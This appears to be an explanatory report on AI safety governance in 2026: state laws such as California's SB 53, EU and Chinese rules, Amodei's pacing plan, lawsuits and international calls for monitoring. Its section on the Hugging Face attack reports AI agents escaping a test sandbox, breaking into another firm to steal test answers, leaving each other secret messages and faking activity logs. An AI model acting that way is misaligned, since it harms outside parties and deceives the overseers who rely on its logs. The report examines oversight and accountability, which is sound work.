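# Would governments accept binding AI safety monitoring, and can AI companies police themselves?

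## What is being proposed, and what do binding monitoring and self-policing mean?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a handful, most of them in the United States or China. In the summer of 2026, some of their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into other organisations' systems during tests. By September, the heads of several of these companies were calling for slower development and for outsiders to monitor their companies' work.

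The first question is whether states would accept binding duties to share AI safety information and let others monitor them. The second is whether a few companies that depend on investors can police themselves openly and consistently enough to deliver safety when nobody enforces their promises. People on every side of the debate use words such as "commitment", "oversight" and "transparency" for very different arrangements, so it helps to distinguish those arrangements first.

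### Laws, treaties and pledges

A national law can bind companies. For example, a legislature can require every frontier developer to report serious incidents, and a regulator can fine a company that fails to report them. The state gives up little by passing such a law, since the information goes to its own officials.

A treaty creates duties that states owe to one another. If the United States and China agreed to admit each other's inspectors to data centres, each government would be opening part of its industry to a rival. Each would usually also need domestic legislation, because treaties rarely bind private companies directly. No police force has authority over the parties, so a state that violates the treaty faces whatever penalty the treaty provides and the other members are willing to impose.

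A pledge is a voluntary promise by a company. The company picks the wording, judges for itself whether it has complied, and can change its mind. A company that breaks a pledge may harm its reputation or lose staff or customers, but it normally faces no legal penalty unless the promise misled consumers or investors.

Monitoring is binding only if a law or treaty requires it and breaches have legal consequences. Self-policing means that companies set their own safety rules, check whether they follow them and correct their own failures, without being legally required to. The central document is usually a safety framework, a published policy in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

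The same measure can be voluntary or binding. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes this difference, citing Reuters. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei described his company's voluntary steps as experiments and made no permanent commitment to them. Because the 14-day wait is voluntary, Anthropic could drop it without breaking any law, which it could not do if a statute required the wait.

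A company can also have both a legally required framework and a voluntary one. Anthropic wrote one to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and keeps another that it drew up for itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who wants stricter rules than Amodei does, sees this as evidence that a company will, if it has to, write one document for the authorities and work from another.

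### What there is to share, and with whom

Information-sharing means passing on incident reports, test results, or facts about capability and computing power. An incident report describes what went wrong, which model and system were involved, and how long it took anyone to notice. Test results record what a model did in testing, such as whether it could exploit software flaws or help someone make a pathogen. Facts about capability include how advanced a company's unreleased models are and how much of its research is now done by AI. Facts about computing power cover how many specialised chips a developer has, where they are and what they are running.

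The value and risks of sharing this information depend on who receives it. Anthropic publishes risk reports with sensitive passages blacked out. A regulator can ask for the full version in confidence. Rival companies could learn from one another's accidents, but trading information and agreeing on plans may violate antitrust law, which prohibits collusion between competitors. TheWrap, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had quietly discussed a standards body to coordinate the testing of their models.

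The existing channels between states are limited. The White House announced an incident-reporting hotline with China in September 2026, but each side decides what to report. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* goes much further, proposing a United Nations process on verification and an international body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

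All sharing carries an exposure cost, meaning what a monitored party loses when monitoring also reveals its military, commercial or security secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the main sticking point in talks between laboratories and outside reviewers is that the information a reviewer needs to judge a model's risks can be a company's most valuable intellectual property. A government could lose even more than a company, since an inventory of chips compiled for safety inspectors would also interest a rival's military planners.

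### Transparency, verification and enforcement

Suppose a company finds that its model broke into another firm's servers during a test. If the company publishes an account of the break-in, that is transparency, but readers learn only what the company chose to write.

Verification means checking whether the company has kept a stated commitment. Suppose the company promised in its safety framework to halt such tests after a break-in and to warn the victim within three days. An outsider would read the logs and talk to the engineers to establish whether the company stopped the tests and sent the warning on time. Enforcement means imposing consequences if it did not. A regulator could fine the company or order it to withdraw the model, or a court could award damages to the victim.

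Monitoring is broader than verification. It is ongoing observation of a developer or a state by an outsider, through reports, inspections, instruments or resident staff. A resident monitor might notice the break-in before the company announces it, even if the company had never promised anything about break-ins.

The closest thing to resident monitoring in the industry began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They are embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company. Reuters reported that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

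METR can therefore observe, check and publish, but it cannot fine anyone or stop a release. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about this difference between bank supervisors and embedded evaluators. A damning METR report might still prompt customers, shareholders or legislators to act, but none of them would have to.

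In June 2026, Amodei himself wrote that voluntary disclosure was no longer adequate and that the US government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

### The main developers and who owns them

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, remains privately funded. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that he would delay a stock-market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

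Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. Meta is also listed, but its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls it through shares that carry extra votes. Both Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI with money from their other businesses. TheWrap puts Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 at $195 billion to $205 billion and Meta's at $130 billion to $145 billion. Elon Musk founded and runs SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, which grew out of a hedge fund he also founded.

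A chief executive who wanted to slow down would have to persuade public shareholders at Anthropic or private backers at OpenAI, but could mostly make the decision alone at Meta.

### Amodei's three-step plan

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026) sets out a plan that raises both questions. He uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The term came from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would need, and wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages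 in support of the statement.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as control over when AI above a specified level of capability appears within a jurisdiction, which could be one country or many. This is more demanding than Amodei's definition, which asks companies to take adequate time over safety and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

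Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

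Amodei's first step is to embed evaluators in every frontier company to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this straight away and called on governments to require it of the other companies.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei wants government help, including a waiver. He also wrote that regulation would be the most effective method, because it reaches companies that refuse to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile piece that quotes the passage, argues that such rules would protect Anthropic from newcomers who cannot afford to comply. Aidan Gomez made a similar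 complaint. He runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer that would have to follow standards written by its larger rivals.

The last step is coordination between democratic governments and authoritarian ones, above all China. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists four levels of agreement, from the most feasible to the hardest:

1. a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
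2. testing of models before release, possibly through a global standards body;
3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement;
4. a substantial cut in the overall rate of development, or a pause.

Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. The comparison is weak on verification. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a commentary in The New Indian Express, points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Amodei would also keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so Beijing would have to cooperate with a country that is openly trying to stay ahead of it.

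By the end of November he had moved further towards supporting legislation. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. He noted that a White House accord had by then recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry. He also wrote, in a line Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

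### Who endorsed which part

Altman agreed with pacing and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators on the same terms. Embedding evaluators was the only part of the plan that drew a specific promise from a second company. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption; he wanted government help with international coordination. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path and linked it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body, but left the details open. Musk's entire endorsement, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, was "Dario is right." Meta and DeepSeek did not respond to TheWrap's request for comment.

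All these executives had something to gain from sounding careful. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and an analyst told TheWrap that investors would be paying partly for its credibility on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if they thought it necessary. He also told them to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability claims.

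In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu called access for evaluators a good step but asked whether Amodei could certify that he could switch off his models. Representative Ro Khanna said the plan did not go nearly far enough and demanded criminal and civil liability, according to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global governance of AI and called on all parties to develop the technology together, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

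### What would count as a yes

To count as fully accepting binding monitoring, the states that host frontier AI developers, above all the United States and China, would have to accept a duty in a treaty. The treaty would have to specify the information they must hand over, let someone they do not control check it, and set a consequence for breach. A summit declaration does not meet this standard. A national law that binds only companies counts as partial acceptance, because it shows that a government will compel its own industry to report but not whether it would let a rival government check the information.

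AI companies can police themselves if they keep specific promises even when they lose money or a competitive lead by doing so, and if outsiders with real access can confirm it. The arrangement must also be stable, meaning that each party does better by keeping it than by quietly breaking it, even as technology and competition change. The danger is defection, when a company breaks a shared commitment for its own advantage, openly or in secret. According to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, companies are tempted to defect because every week that one holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. One careful company would not be enough because, as Amodei argues, a single developer that ignores the rules could put the public in danger.

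## Which governments already compel AI companies to report and open up?

By December 2026, California, the European Union and China had laws in force that require AI companies to report to the authorities. New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. All five bind the largest developers, but they mostly require a company to tell officials what it has done or what went wrong, and few let officials inspect for themselves.

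### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 came first, and the other two states copied much of it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, counting any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must meet additional requirements.

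A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

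Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under it. New York's law has the same gap.

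SB 53 also makes some formerly voluntary safety commitments legally binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released a coding model that Altman had placed in the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's commitments were by then legally binding in California, so the attorney general could take the accusation to court. But each company still writes its own framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

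New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate has the same thresholds and definition of an incident as California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

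New York is also setting up a permanent office for AI inside its Department of Financial Services. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must give the office a statement of its ownership and contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can write further rules, including rules on what companies must report after an incident, so the legislature does not have to amend the statute each time the technology changes.

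Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires AI developers to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). It is also the first American law to require audits. Developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start on January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same start date for the duty to have a framework.

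The AI company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California is trying to address this with two bills, signed by Governor Newsom in September 2026, that set standards for AI auditors and create a public register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

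On November 18, Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts. Under their proposals, the state would license auditors and might assign them to companies itself. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, and officials could order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to build more capable AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations are not law, but legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Newsom is about to hand over to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra.

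### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to test and secure the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties began in August 2025.

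Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

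China's rules grew out of its control of online content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require any company that offers the public a service capable of shaping opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Inspectors can require the company to explain its training data, its labelling rules and how the algorithm works. The assessment deals mainly with forbidden output, such as text that violates "core socialist values", and much less with whether a model could escape its developer's control.

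Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set the shortest deadlines anywhere. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These rules cover every kind of network failure and were not written for AI.

| Law | Companies | Reports and deadlines | Who can look inside | Maximum penalty | Start |
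|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Incidents within 15 days; internal-risk summaries, normally quarterly | Nobody | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-risk summaries; ownership statement every two years | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
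| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers; audits above $500 million revenue | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-risk summaries | An auditor the company hires, yearly | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Notice within two weeks of the threshold; serious incidents "without undue delay" | The Commission or its experts | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
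| China, generative AI and incident rules | Public services that can shape opinion; all network operators for incidents | Assessment and algorithm filing; serious incidents within one to four hours | Internet regulators | Suspension of the service, and fines | August 2023; incident rules November 2025 |

### What OpenAI owed after the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first real test of these laws. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Agents built on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

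If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 21, the latest possible date, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 5. But the deadline applies only to a critical safety incident, of which the statute recognises four kinds. Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and three of the four kinds require actual harm: theft of a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, or a catastrophe that has already happened.

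The remaining kind of incident a developer must report is a model deceiving it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably owed no report on this ground. The agents might simply have used every available means to complete the task. The condition about testing was probably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape. The catastrophe condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack caused little financial loss and no injuries.

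California's officials reached the same conclusion. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026). Both judgments came before METR published its investigation in late August, which found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving the developer, but the state would still have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

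New York and Illinois could not require anything in July because their laws had not taken effect. If the same event happened in January 2027, the reporting deadline would be 72 hours, but the definition of a critical safety incident would be the same, so it would be just as unclear whether the event qualified. A shorter deadline does not help if the company can reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

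In Europe OpenAI's position was weaker. It and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets specific deadlines where the AI Act says only "without undue delay". The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack involving the model, so the deadline here would have been July 26. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. However, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that, according to a Commission official, the rules do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

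A court might not accept that reading. Article 55 supports it by covering risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use, but OpenAI had not released one of the two models. OpenAI's lawyers could also point out that the attack took place before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so it had no obligations there. A Chinese developer in its position might have had few obligations either. China's generative AI measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, and its incident rules require the operator of the damaged network to report. That operator would have had four hours to do so. The developer would have had to report only if its own systems had also been damaged.

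So internal testing falls wholly or partly outside the rules almost everywhere. The American state laws require companies to summarize their assessments of risks from internal use, but only the assessments they have chosen to carry out. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty rewards companies for assessing less. This gap is serious because developers use their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

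Politicians and companies have since changed their positions. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required audits and a means of shutting models down. SB 53 was the compromise that followed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress at the time and had a political incentive to say so, but SB 1047 did go further than SB 53. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants a tougher SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

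### Suing under older laws

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer protection statute, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. He did not base the case on SB 53. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation.

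OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has been open about its own investigation (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on either side's claims.

The consumer claim shows how a voluntary promise can become enforceable. OpenAI chose to describe its testing to the public, and Bonta alleges that it assured people of strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring signs that agents were getting out. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. If a court agrees, OpenAI will be liable for misdescribing its safety practices, even though no statute required it to follow the practices it described.

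The Federal Trade Commission can use the same theory nationally. The agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Under its long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The subpoenas may matter more than any penalty because they let investigators compel a company to produce internal documents, a power SB 53 does not give them. However, the president appoints the agency's leaders, who can drop an inquiry.

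The theory has several weaknesses as a way of enforcing safety promises. It works best on statements about the present. "We monitor every test" is either true or false, but a company that promised in 2024 to pause at some level of danger, and did not pause in 2026, may have meant it at the time. Courts also tend to treat phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as advertising that nobody relies on.

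It is also unclear who was misled. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to help with homework may never have thought about how OpenAI isolates its experiments, and Hugging Face was attacked whether or not it had believed OpenAI's assurances. This is presumably why Bonta added the nuisance claim, which does not depend on any promise. California courts have held paint makers liable for lead paint in homes under such a claim, but a trial judge in the state rejected a similar case against opioid manufacturers in 2021.

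The size of the fines is another limit. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, at $2,500 each, the total would be $200,000. The total would be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every user who saw one, but nobody can predict which method it would choose. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. A court order to change practices would affect a company more than either kind of fine.

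The theory also makes companies liable for what they say, so their safest course may be to publish less. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly fix this by requiring publication and banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but both excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The European Commission is planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, though they could slip to January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Publicly, the Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is studying the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and had the answers by November 24. The Commission wants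 to know how many incidents there were, whether they hit European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments. A formal case would add to tension with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

### Washington and the states

Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review noted. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, so a president cannot do it by order. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

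The Trump administration prefers to leave safety largely to the companies. In late September 2026, the heads of the top AI companies met Trump in Washington to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The accord that followed is voluntary and does not override the state laws.

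Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. Neither bill has passed, and both will lapse if they are still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027.

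The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January they will decide which bills get a hearing and will be able to subpoena companies. They cannot make law alone, since Trump can veto a bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Congress could strike a deal that pairs a national safety law with a ban on separate state AI laws. Many companies want such a ban because it would leave them with one set of rules.

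Not all Democrats side with the states. Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna wants a federal AI safety institute with regulatory powers instead. Overriding state laws could strengthen or weaken monitoring, depending on what replaces them. SB 53 already yields to federal law where the two conflict, and it lets a developer report under a federal system if California judges that system at least as strict.

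### Who receives the reports, and who else may see them

In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. That office or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The statute does not mention foreign governments. The rules are stricter for summaries of internal risk, the documents most likely to reveal what an unreleased model can do. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the clause that permits sharing does not cover them.

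New York's office can choose to send both kinds of document to "other governmental entities". The act does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether a foreign regulator would count. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws. They will publish only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

Arnold and Llerena find the limits on sharing hard to justify, because the federal government would have to lead the response if a report revealed a threat to national security. They also point to Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement with them. This is the clearest legal route by which one government could pass a developer's secrets to another, but it is optional and works only between authorities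 that already trust each other. Under China's incident rules, provincial regulators pass reports up to the national regulator, and no foreign authority has a right to see them. A Chinese official who wanted to know what had happened inside OpenAI in July had to rely on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR chose to publish.

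## Which governments back shared international monitoring of AI, and which resist it?

No government has agreed to let an international body inspect the frontier developers on its territory. The leaders of 20 countries have asked for an institution that might one day do so. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, rejects the idea. China supports global governance of AI under the United Nations, but it has made no known offer to let foreigners check its own laboratories.

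### The leaders' call for control

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement during the UN General Assembly on September 21, 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which is barely a page long. The leaders make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
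2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

The word "mandatory" appears only in the first request, which the leaders address to companies, and no signatory promised to propose a law requiring the tests. Testing before release would also have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them.

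The third request goes furthest, because it mentions verification. But a government could explore an institution for years, decide against it and still have fulfilled the request. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement creates no agency, sets no thresholds and requires no tests. Governments would have to negotiate all of that later.

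The leaders did not ask anyone to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also observed. They did mention warnings that development could outpace the world's ability to manage the risks. One passage resembles *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement in which employees of AI companies wrote that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to address risks and strengthen oversight. The leaders wrote that the same groups "must act now" toward the same aims, and did not mention buying time. They also said that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Kenya and South Africa signed, and a call to slow down might have been less acceptable to governments that are still waiting for those benefits.

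Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which brought the total to 22 signatures.

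France did not sign at the launch. It is not on the list that the Finnish president's office published, and DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*, which relays Politico's reporting, names France, Italy and Poland among the absentees. Britain, the United States and China were also missing. Other leaders can still sign the statement.

Most of the signatories have little to lose from monitoring. Canada has Cohere and the Emirates are building very large data centres, but inspectors of the most advanced models would spend nearly all their time in the United States and China. Britain, which did not sign, has more at stake than most because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Even so, the signatories have a good argument for monitoring. If an American or Chinese model causes damage in Norway, Norwegians will suffer from a decision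 in which they had no say. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, so the safeguards need international cooperation.

The two organisers have been flexible about the institution's form. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he too would prefer a similar agency within the UN, but as a concession to Trump he wanted to leave other options open so that nobody would reject the plan merely because the UN was involved. Støre suggested that the smaller G7 or G20 might take up the subject with more focus.

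Some critics think this approach is too slow. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that negotiating a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on undisturbed. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing laws, including those against computer crime, and to threaten executives with prison. He is probably right about the timing, but European and American laws cannot do much about a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in either market. Governments could also enforce existing law while they negotiate.

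### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing an announcement by the Canadian prime minister's office, lists ten companies that also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

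The Paris Call is more detailed than the leaders' statement, and the signatories describe what they will do themselves. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out the main commitments, based on the French presidency's account:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models, covering cyberattacks, biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and loss of control.
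- They will publish the results that are not sensitive in a standard format, in a repository open to everyone.
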